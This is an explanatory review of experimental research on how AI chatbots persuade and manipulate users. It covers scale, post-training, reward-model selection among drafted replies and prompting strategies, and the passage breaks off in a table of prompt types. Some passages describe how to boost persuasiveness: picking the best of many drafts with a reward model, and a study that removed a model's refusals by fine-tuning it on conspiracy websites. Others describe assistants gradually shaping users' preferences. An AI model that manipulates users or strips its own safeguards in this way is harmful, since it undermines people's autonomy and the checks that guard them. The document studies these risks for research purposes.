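# How AI influence on users could grow with persuasive skill and better knowledge of the user

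## What is measured, and why AI influence might grow

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reply to messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue a piece of text from a very large amount of writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, about politics and many other subjects. These conversations can change what a user thinks of a policy, a product or a charity, whether or not anyone built the system to do that.

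Researchers at universities, AI companies and government bodies measure these changes in experiments. Models may get better at arguing, and they may also gain far more information about each user through long chats and stored memories. How much influence either would add depends on what the experiments measure and on how people use the systems outside experiments.

### Attitudes, beliefs, preferences and behavior

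A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that rent control reduces the number of new apartments. An attitude is a person's evaluation of a thing or a proposal. Experimenters usually measure attitudes by asking how strongly people agree with a written statement, such as "The government should introduce rent control." Someone may accept every factual claim against rent control and still favor it because they care most about people who already rent.

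The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", which separates it from judgments of fact and from judgments about one item alone. An agreement rating covers only one item, so it can miss a change in preference. Suppose a voter rates higher spending on hospitals at 70 out of 100 and higher spending on schools at 65. A persuader who raises both ratings by ten points changes two attitudes but not their order. Raising only the schools rating by ten points would reverse the order, and the voter might then choose schools if the budget covers just one of them.

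Behavior is what the person goes on to do, such as vote, sign, buy or donate. Economists have largely not adopted Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences through choices alone, without reference to mental states. A choice also reflects habit, cost and the available options, and people often act inconsistently with the attitudes they report. Some experiments therefore add a task with real stakes. In one experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants give away any part of a £1 bonus. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked first for a commitment in principle and then for one that involved money.

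An assistant could also change what its users want without arguing for anything. If it suggests the same sort of vacation, diet or career move month after month, users' tastes may drift toward its suggestions. Any lasting change of this kind counts as preference shaping, whether or not it is intended, and ratings taken before and after a single conversation are a poor way to detect it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

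Writers on AI use "persuasion" in a narrow and a wide sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Experimenters mostly need the wide sense because, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language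 Statistics* (2024), a person or an AI system told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative methods.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance by working unnoticed. If going unnoticed is the test, it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative. Widening the test to every non-rational influence would include too much, such as graphic pictures of the harm smoking does and dressing up for a job interview. The second family treats manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello but also leaves out nagging. The third treats manipulation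 as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging, though most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

These difficulties carry over to the literature on AI. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds the "bypassing reason" test both too broad and too narrow, and points out that taking another person's word for something is not conscious reasoning, yet testimony is hardly manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) claims only that covertness is a common mark of manipulation, neither necessary nor sufficient for it. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach, for example, may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. A chatbot can also blur the line by backing its case with twenty statistics in a few minutes. Each has the form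 of a reason that the user could check, but few users will check twenty figures, and any false ones will pass as argument.

Intent is another problem, because many definitions of manipulation require it and it is unsettled whether a language model can have intentions. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act partly avoid this question because they do not require that any human meant to deceive, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). They exempt "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason if it explains the AI system's objectives and how the system works. The Act prohibits manipulation only where it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

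Akbulut and colleagues measure harm in the process separately from harm in the outcome. For the process, they count how often a model uses manipulative cues, which they call its propensity. For the outcome, they measure how much participants change their beliefs and behavior. They call this "persuasive" efficacy because participants may be responding to honest arguments as well as manipulative cues. The same caution applies to any agreement rating, which can rise by the same amount whether the user weighed a sound argument or accepted an invented number.

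### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a typical design with adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned them to conditions. In the main condition, participants exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

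Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about cause. People who seek out a debate with a chatbot may be unusually open-minded or already in doubt. Randomly assigning who has the conversation evens out such differences across large groups. If the gap between the groups at the end is too big to be chance, it can then be attributed to the conversation.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group.

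| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the persuader | 47 | 60 |
| Control group | 47 | 48 |

The first group rose by 13 points, but the control group rose by one point without hearing any argument, perhaps because the questions made people think. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups afterwards, 60 − 48 = 12 percentage points (pp). This is the average effect, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. It would be 12 points if everyone moved by 12, or if one person in five moved by 60 and nobody else moved.

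Another random draw of 2,000 people would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Suppose the standard deviation of individual ratings, roughly their typical distance from the average, is 30 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000), or about 1.34 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 9.4 to 14.6 pp. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 people per group, the interval would run from 3.7 to 20.3 pp, too wide to tell a weak persuader from a very strong one.

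Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise. People who start high tend to end high, and the adjustment removes that predictable part of the variation. If the ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 18 points instead of 30, and the interval for the larger experiment narrows to between 10.4 and 13.6 pp.

A comparison between persuaders needs its own interval. Suppose a rival persuader, also with 1,000 people and no adjustment, reaches 8 pp, with an interval from 5.4 to 10.6. The two persuaders' intervals overlap, but the interval for the 4 pp difference between them runs from 1.4 to 6.6, which excludes zero. The same 4 pp makes the stronger persuader "50% more persuasive", so such percentages mean little without the percentage-point effects behind them.

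What a persuasion effect measures depends on the control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had their control participants chat with an AI about a neutral subject, so their comparison subtracts the effect of a friendly conversation itself. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards with one-sided information on the topic, so their comparison measures what the conversation adds to reading that information. An effect of 5 percentage points relative to the cards could therefore reflect a stronger persuader than the same effect relative to a neutral chat.

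A confidence interval accounts only for random error. Results can also be biased if participants report the answer they think the researchers want, or if more people quit one condition than another, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Recontacting people weeks later helps with the first problem and also measures persistence, the share of the effect that remains. Some evaluations skip the comparison between conditions and ask raters how persuasive a text seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) reject this method, arguing that perceived and actual effectiveness rarely correlate.

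### Model scale, post-training and the user model

Model scale here means the amount of computation used in a model's first, general training, when it learns to predict text. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which matches the figure that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues list for one such model. Because the models compared differ in scale by factors of thousands, researchers plot scale logarithmically and estimate how many points of persuasion each tenfold increase adds. Companies often keep their figures secret, so the values for well-known commercial models are estimates by outsiders.

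Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. It turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, and it can also train a special skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples, such as conversations that changed people's minds. Another method uses a second model, called a reward model, to score possible replies, for instance by how far each is predicted to move the reader's opinion. The system then sends the reply with the highest score. Two models of equal scale can therefore behave very differently. Prompting, by contrast, gives written instructions to a finished model.

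A user model is what the AI system represents about the person in the conversation, such as their age, political views, worries or current mood. Part of it may be explicit, as when researchers put a participant's party and earlier answers in the prompt, or when an assistant saves notes from past chats. The rest may exist only as patterns in the system's internal computations, formed from what the user has written. This information has persuasive value only when the system adapts its message to it, which is called personalization. The gain from personalization depends on the person's susceptibility, meaning whether they respond better to, for example, an appeal to fairness than to a list of costs.

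### From one conversation to total influence

The argument that AI influence will grow runs through five quantities. As a first approximation, they multiply:

total shift ≈ effect of one contact × (1 + gain from knowing the user) × number of contacts × persistence × consistency of direction

There are reasons to expect growth at each point. Larger models and better post-training could increase the effect of one contact. Saved memories and longer conversations give an AI system more knowledge of the user, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that the system can also adjust its approach to each reply and influence the user gradually, in steps too small to notice. People may turn to assistants more often and for more kinds of decisions. Repetition might make changes last. Because a few companies supply the models that very many people use, a slant in one model could push all of its users the same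 way.

Because the terms are multiplied, one weak term can hold back the total. If the effect of one contact doubles while the number of contacts halves, the total stays the same. Chen and colleagues start from the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which a person must receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory studies pay people to receive the message, but a campaign has to find willing listeners. A voter who closes the chat window after one line adds nothing to the total, however good the argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues caution that exposure can matter more for mass persuasion than the strength of each message. An everyday assistant is in a better position than a campaign because its users open the conversation themselves, but most of them want help with tasks such as finding a recipe or writing a spreadsheet formula. Only conversations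 in which the model pushes a view count as contacts here, so the number of contacts depends on the model's propensity to do so as well as on traffic.

Contacts and persistence cannot simply be multiplied, because an effect fades between conversations. In an invented example, each conversation adds 4 points and half of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The shift is 4 points after one conversation, 6 after two and 7 after three, and it never exceeds 8. In general, the ceiling is the effect of a single conversation divided by (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share that survives. If 90% survived, the ceiling would be 40 points. For a frequent user, a change in persistence can therefore matter far more than extra conversations. The scale also limits the shift, because someone who already agrees at 85 out of 100 can move up by only 15 points.

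Consistency of direction ranges from 1, when every contact pushes the same way, to 0, when opposing pushes cancel. If three contacts in four favor a proposal and one opposes it, consistency is 0.5. Rival campaigns with equally good AI systems could bring it close to zero. An assistant that reinforces whatever each user already thinks could also do this. Supporters and opponents would then move in opposite directions, but the population's average view would not change.

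The five quantities also affect one another. Frequent contact with users gives a system more material for its user model, which could strengthen all its later attempts to persuade them. It also gives users more chances to notice that the assistant keeps steering them, and people who recognize an attempt to persuade them may discount it or stop using the product. Training a model to argue harder could therefore raise its score in a single paid conversation but lower its influence over a year.

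## What model size adds to a single written message

The simplest form of AI influence to study is a short written argument that a person reads once. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reported the first detailed measurements of how the effect of such a message changes with the size of the model that writes it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a revised version as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). Both papers report the same experiment, run in April and May 2024. Its strongest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo, are now several generations old, so its results are mainly useful as a baseline for later work.

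### Twenty-four models and one task

Twenty-two of the 24 models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. A developer releases a family of models in several sizes, usually with a similar design and training text, so comparisons within a family come close to isolating the effect of size. The sizes of the other two models, which were commercial, are secret. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each as a cautious lower bound, although unconfirmed reports put the figure near 1.7 trillion.

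Differences in post-training could easily have outweighed differences in size, so the researchers took the open models before any post-training and fine-tuned each one on the same 10,000 examples of general instructions and answers, none of them chosen to teach persuasion. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, they compared three public datasets for this fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. All three versions persuaded people about as well as the version tuned by Meta, Llama's developer. The two commercial models kept their makers' post-training.

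Each model wrote three arguments of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, for a total of 720 messages. The positions included abolishing the Electoral College, tightening border restrictions and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers picked issues on which earlier studies had shown that opinions could change. This makes effects easier to detect, and probably larger than they would be on questions where people have already made up their minds.

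The team recruited 25,982 US adults online and randomly assigned each to one policy issue. About 75% read one AI message, 5% read one written by human researchers, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy on a 0–100 scale. Nobody rated the policy beforehand, so the team adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge instead.

### Estimating the effect of size

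The assignment probabilities imply about 350 readers for each of the 14 smallest models and about 2,400 for each commercial one. With 30 messages per model, each message from a small model had only about 12 readers, far too few to judge it alone. The researchers therefore first estimated each message's persuasive effect, using the control group for the same issue. They then fitted a line through all the estimates in a meta-analysis, which pools results and gives more weight to the precise ones. The meta-analysis also allowed for variation around the line between messages, models and issues.

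With *N* for the number of parameters, the fitted line is:

expected effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln *N* − average of ln *N*)

The slope of 1.26 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.87. It was similar when the researchers allowed for differences between model families, left out the smallest model or assumed that the commercial models had up to a trillion parameters or more.

The 5.77 pp is the effect at the middle of the line. The researchers attach it to a model of 37.9 billion parameters, the ordinary average of the 24 sizes. But the formula uses the logarithm of size, and the average of the logarithms corresponds to a model of only about 6 billion parameters. If 5.77 pp is the effect at that size instead, the fitted effect is about 0.1 pp for the smallest model, Pythia-70M, and about 10.7 pp for a model of 300 billion parameters. This agrees better with the paper's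 own estimate of a ceiling near 12 pp. The difference between these two models, about 10.5 pp, is the same either way.

### What a log law means

In a logarithmic law, multiplying the size by a fixed factor always adds the same amount. A tenfold increase adds 2.30 to the natural logarithm of *N*, so it adds 2.30 × 1.26, or about 2.9 pp. Doubling the size adds about 0.9 pp. The table shows the fitted line over three tenfold increases.

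| Parameters | Fitted effect (pp) | Parameters added in the step | Gain per added billion (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.1 | – | – |
| 700 million | 3.0 | 0.63 billion | 4.6 |
| 7 billion | 5.9 | 6.3 billion | 0.46 |
| 70 billion | 8.8 | 63 billion | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same 2.9 pp, so each added billion parameters adds a tenth as much as in the previous step. The same is true of each added unit of computation if the amount of training text stays fixed. Developers who also use ten times as much text need a hundred times as much computation for each step, and they still gain only 2.9 pp if the extra text does nothing for persuasion. The researchers also tested the amount of training text as a measure of size and found it a much poorer predictor than the parameter count.

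The preprint describes the best models of 2024 as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size, but on the fitted line that difference in size reduces the effect by 2.9 pp, more than a quarter. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human messages. But a nonsignificant difference does not show that two models are equal. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 30 points, a comparison between groups of 350 and 2,400 readers has a margin of error of three to four points. The fitted line predicts a gap of 4.7 pp between models with 7 billion and 300 billion parameters. The slope is better evidence than any single pair because it draws on all 24 models.

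The benefit of size also varied by issue. Messages about affirmative action had small effects that grew little with model size, while messages about privatizing veterans' healthcare had much larger effects that grew more. Perhaps size multiplies an issue's effect instead of adding a fixed number of points. The correlation between an issue's average effect and how much that effect grew with model size was 0.35, but the interval, from −0.43 to 0.86, is too wide to tell.

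### Task completion and the idea of a ceiling

To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored the messages for length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored each message from 0 to 3 for task completion, giving one point for each basic requirement it met: being in legible English, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgments. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time and then scored the whole set.

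Of these features, only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher. When the researchers adjusted for the score, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant.

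An invented example shows how this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a competent message moves its readers by 10 points and a failed one doesn't move them at all. A small model that succeeds 30% of the time averages 3 points, a larger one that succeeds 90% of the time averages 9, and a perfectly reliable one averages 10. Size raises the average without making any competent message more convincing, so further growth adds nothing once a model never fails. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo already had the maximum score of 3, which was the preprint's basis for inferring "an imminent ceiling" on what size could add to static messages.

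The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the example suggests. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they could not randomly assign models a task-completion score. Larger models may also choose better facts or handle likely objections better. If these unmeasured qualities rise with the score, adjusting for the score would remove their contribution too. The score is also very coarse. A dull but correct leaflet and a brilliant one both get the full 3 points, so a model with a perfect score no longer makes basic mistakes but may still have room to improve its arguments.

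A logarithmic curve rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. If the fitted line continued beyond the data, it would add another 2.9 percentage points at 3 trillion parameters and 5.8 at 30 trillion. Persuasiveness would reach a ceiling only if the task-completion explanation is right or the true curve is not logarithmic.

### From the preprint to the published paper

The published version includes such a curve. Hackenburg and colleagues compared five shapes and found that a log-logistic function, which levels off toward a maximum, fitted best. It predicts that a message from a 3-trillion-parameter model would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one from a 300-billion-parameter model, and that a message from a 30-trillion-parameter model would be 1.25 pp more persuasive. A power law, which is also commonly used to model diminishing returns, would allow perhaps as much as 5 pp.

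The data only weakly distinguish these curves. The log-logistic curve fits better than the logarithmic one by about 9 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit, and many statisticians would call that a considerable margin. The margin is only 1.5 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes complicated curves more heavily. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average errors were 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. Curves that are nearly indistinguishable up to 300 billion parameters therefore give very different forecasts beyond that size. Those forecasts also depend on two commercial models of unknown size. If both have 1.7 trillion parameters, the log-logistic curve, which levels off, fits even better.

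The preprint and the journal article report the same main estimates, 5.77 and 1.26, but the article's conclusions are more cautious. Its title no longer includes "log scaling law". In the preprint, size appears to help only so far as it improves task completion, whereas the article calls task completion a "potential mediator", a possible intermediate step between size and persuasion. The preprint's abstract states that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages, which the published abstract changes to "may not much increase". The article also limits its prediction to single political messages from models with no special training in persuasion and no information about the reader.

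### How far the result reaches

Those limits don't cover several ways a model could become more persuasive. The prompts asked for a persuasive argument of about 200 words and suggested no strategy. That length leaves little room for evidence, so a larger model may know more relevant facts than a smaller one but have no space to use them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have persuasive abilities that don't show in such a short text. They also describe their results as a possible lower bound on what a model trained for persuasion could achieve with one message.

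The experiment used the models' messages without selecting the best. The messages' effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 pp after allowing for differences between models and issues. If that variation follows a normal distribution, the best of three messages is on average about 2.9 pp better than a typical one, which is as much as a tenfold increase in model size adds. Selection might therefore rival a large increase in size at much lower cost, though a persuader would need some way to recognize the best message in advance, such as a test audience or a reward model. Part of the variation may also come from models being better at some issues than others, which would reduce the gain from choosing among one model's messages on one issue.

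Models have also changed in more than size since 2024. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how well commercial models from 2025 could persuade people that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Chatbots raised the share of people in favor by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The single-message result could still hold, because participants in the 2026 study talked with the chatbots instead of reading one text, and the study measured the share of supporters instead of average agreement. But the study suggests that the near-equality between AI and human messages in 2024 is a poor guide to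 what newer systems can do in other formats.

The finding about small models has held up better because it does not depend on a forecast. An open model with 7 to 13 billion parameters and modest general fine-tuning could already write messages about as persuasive as those written by researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that more people and groups could afford to run influence campaigns than previously assumed. Cheap models can increase total influence by increasing the number of contacts, even if the effect of each one stays the same. Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, concluded that governments may need to worry less about model size than about targeting, repetition and interactive dialogue.

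Early evidence on dialogue was mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interaction designed to make people think harder about an issue was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the much larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, however, conversation was more persuasive than static text, and post-training and prompting mattered more than model size.

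## What size, training and prompting add in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effects of model size, post-training and prompting in live conversations. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues, from mortgage rates to public-sector strikes. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The study appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December.

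### Conversation against a static message

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking with the model that wrote it. GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. From these figures, the messages moved readers by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 points or slightly more. Over a third of the GPT-4o effect remained a month later.

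The comparison does not isolate the benefit of interaction. A chatbot can answer a participant's objections, but over seven turns it also writes far more than 200 words and holds the participant's attention for longer. Separating these effects would require a static text as long as a whole conversation, which the study did not include. This hardly matters to someone choosing between a leaflet and a chatbot, since the chatbot has both advantages.

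### What ten times the computation adds

The analysis of scale covered seventeen models. The researchers gave most of the open models the same training on 100,000 general conversations. These models ranged from Qwen1.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, to Llama 3, with 405 billion. The others, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, had their developers' own post-training, which differs between companies and is mostly secret. The researchers then fitted a straight line between each model's persuasive effect and the logarithm of the computation used to pre-train it.

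| Models on the line | Gain per tenfold computation (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same post-training for every model | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the cleanest measure of scale because its models all had the same post-training. The last row is harder to interpret. Its interval includes 1.59 as well as zero, so it does not show that size stops mattering in commercial products. There were few such models, outsiders had to estimate the size of most of them, and differences in post-training could hide a real effect of size. For example, by the preprint's estimates, Grok 3 used about 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o. On the line for all models, that difference corresponds to a gain of 1.7 pp, but Grok 3 reached 9.05 pp and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.76 pp.

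A flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line. The conversations therefore show no sign of the leveling off that the same group had inferred for single messages, although the test could miss a slight one. According to the preprint, conversation may benefit more from scale than single messages do. That depends on how one converts the earlier study's 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters into a gain per tenfold increase in computation. The converted gain is 1.45 pp if the training text grows in proportion to the model, which is slightly less than the gain in conversation, but 2.9 pp if the amount of text stays fixed, which is more.

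A University of Oxford summary (2025) lists as a key finding that model size "isn't the main driver" of persuasion. This holds for the next step up from today's largest models, because another tenfold increase in computation would be so expensive, but not for the whole range of models in the experiment. The largest model with the common post-training used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. At 1.83 percentage points per tenfold increase, that difference adds 6.8 points, more than any change in prompting or post-training achieved in the study.

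Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This allows a rough forecast. A fivefold increase is 0.70 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the yearly gain from scale alone is

0.70 × 1.59 ≈ 1.1 pp

Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth is four- to sixfold, which gives a yearly gain of 1.0 to 1.2 pp. The slope adds more uncertainty, since its interval puts the gain at 0.7 to 1.5 pp. With the slope for developers' own models, the best estimate would be only 0.2 pp a year. All these figures assume that the line continues beyond the models in the study and that post-training stays the same, although post-training has changed.

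### Two versions of GPT-4o

The third experiment included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as equal in scale and different only in post-training. The newer version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive in a direct comparison.

Matching this gain through scale would take about 160 times as much computation, based on the trend line for all models. That is a little over three years of growth at Epoch AI's rate. OpenAI made the change in under eight months, and the study contains no indication that the company was aiming for political persuasion.

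The comparison is weak because OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed. The company may have altered more than the post-training, and with only two versions to compare, outsiders can't tell which change mattered. The researchers could control post-training only where they did it themselves, as in their second experiment.

### Copying good conversations and choosing among replies

The second experiment tested two ways of training Llama 3.1 for persuasion, using versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained the models to imitate 9,270 especially persuasive dialogues from the first experiment.

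For the other method, the researchers built a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how far the participant's opinion would move. At every turn of a live conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers also combined the methods by having the model fine-tuned in the first method write the drafts.

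The reward model added 2.32 percentage points on average. Imitation added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and combining the two had no significant extra benefit.

The explanation for why choosing among drafts worked better than copying successful dialogues is partly interpretation. A participant may have changed their opinion a lot because they were easy to persuade, and a model trained on that dialogue then learns to copy sentences that did little. Imitation also pulls every reply toward the typical successful one. The reward model instead compares replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation, so it only has to identify which draft is a little better than the others.

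Small advantages of this kind can add up. If the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than a typical one. A judge that recognizes quality imperfectly captures only part of this:

gain per reply ≈ 1.63 × accuracy of the judge × spread of the drafts

Accuracy here means the correlation between the judge's scores and the true effects. Suppose it is 0.2 and the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 pp. The gain is 0.33 pp per reply, or 2.3 pp over seven replies if the gains add up. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that even a poor judge could produce an effect of the size observed.

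The formula also helps explain why the method did less for commercial models. In the second experiment, the reward model made no difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (−0.08 pp). In the third, with 20 drafts per turn, it added 0.80 pp to the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training makes a model's answers more uniform, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. In the example above, a spread one-third as wide would reduce the total from 2.3 to about 0.8 pp. Drafting 20 replies instead of 12 helps little, because the best of 20 is only 1.87 standard deviations above the average.

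The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 to 9 percentage points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 8.62. GPT-4o's initial training probably used about 50 times as much computation as Llama's. The researchers conclude that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems from small open models and so avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

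The small model wrote the replies, but GPT-4o, which the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, chose which ones to send. The full system therefore depended on a large commercial model. Someone copying the method would also need tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, and would have to draft a dozen replies for each one sent. A small open reward model might work nearly as well, since even a weak judge can help, but Hackenburg and colleagues don't report testing one.

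### Training in successive stages

A later experiment produced nearly the opposite ranking of methods. For *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in three stages and measured how persuasive its texts were after each one.

They started from a version that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, which removed the remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on pairs of claims and supporting arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic. Finally, they used preference optimization. They paired arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved readers by at least two points more than the other, and trained the model to make the more persuasive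 argument more probable relative to the less persuasive one.

The 835 participants, all US residents, each read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and the future of the penny. The texts came at random from the model after its first, second or third stage, from GPT-4, or from a control set. The models adapted their texts to each reader's age, politics, values and other details. Participants had to spend at least 45 seconds on each text and rated their agreement before and after reading.

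Average agreement rose by 0.103 scale points after texts from the conspiracy-trained model and by 0.178 after texts from the model with persuasion training. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations and statistically significant. With preference optimization, the average increase was only slightly larger, at 0.185. Texts from GPT-4 raised agreement by 0.055, the same as the control texts.

Fine-tuning on persuasive examples worked here, although it had failed in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers* study. The models' earlier training probably explains much of the difference. The Llama models in *Levers* had already been trained on 100,000 conversations and could argue a case when told to. A model most recently trained on conspiracy websites may first have to learn how to write a focused argument, and examples are a good way to teach that. No group received persuasion training without conspiracy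 training, so the result applies only to a model that has had this unusual earlier training.

Preference optimization produced no detectable further gain, but the results don't rule one out either. Calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for its extra effect runs from about −0.05 to 0.06 scale points. The gain from persuasion training was 0.076, so a further gain almost that large would still fit the data. Dalmiere and colleagues note that both stages used the same dataset, which may have left little new to learn in the second. The result is also consistent with the success of the reward model, which learned from far more human responses and chose among finished replies without changing the persuading model.

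There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. The researchers did not preregister it, which they describe as an oversight. Each control text was a single sentence stating the position, for example that the penny should stay in circulation, so the controls were not neutral. Personalized arguments from GPT-4 did no better than these sentences, which is odd given that static messages from GPT-4o moved British readers by about 7 percentage points. A supplementary analysis of how the effects varied with people's initial attitudes estimates differences between conditions for typical participants that don't match the group averages, so its conclusions need checking.

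Training can also change a model's own behavior by trial and error. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which reinforces behavior that earns a reward, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model became significantly more persuasive, even toward models not used in its training, but remained less persuasive than the leading commercial models. Its audience was made up only of other language models, so the result is weak evidence about persuading people.

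### Eight ways to instruct a persuader

Changing a model's written instructions requires no training and costs almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each persuading model one of eight prompts, most based on research into human persuasion.

| Prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |
| Information | Offer many facts and much evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views first, then argue |
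| Storytelling | Use personal experiences and narratives |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar people |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's moral values |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of these, or use none |

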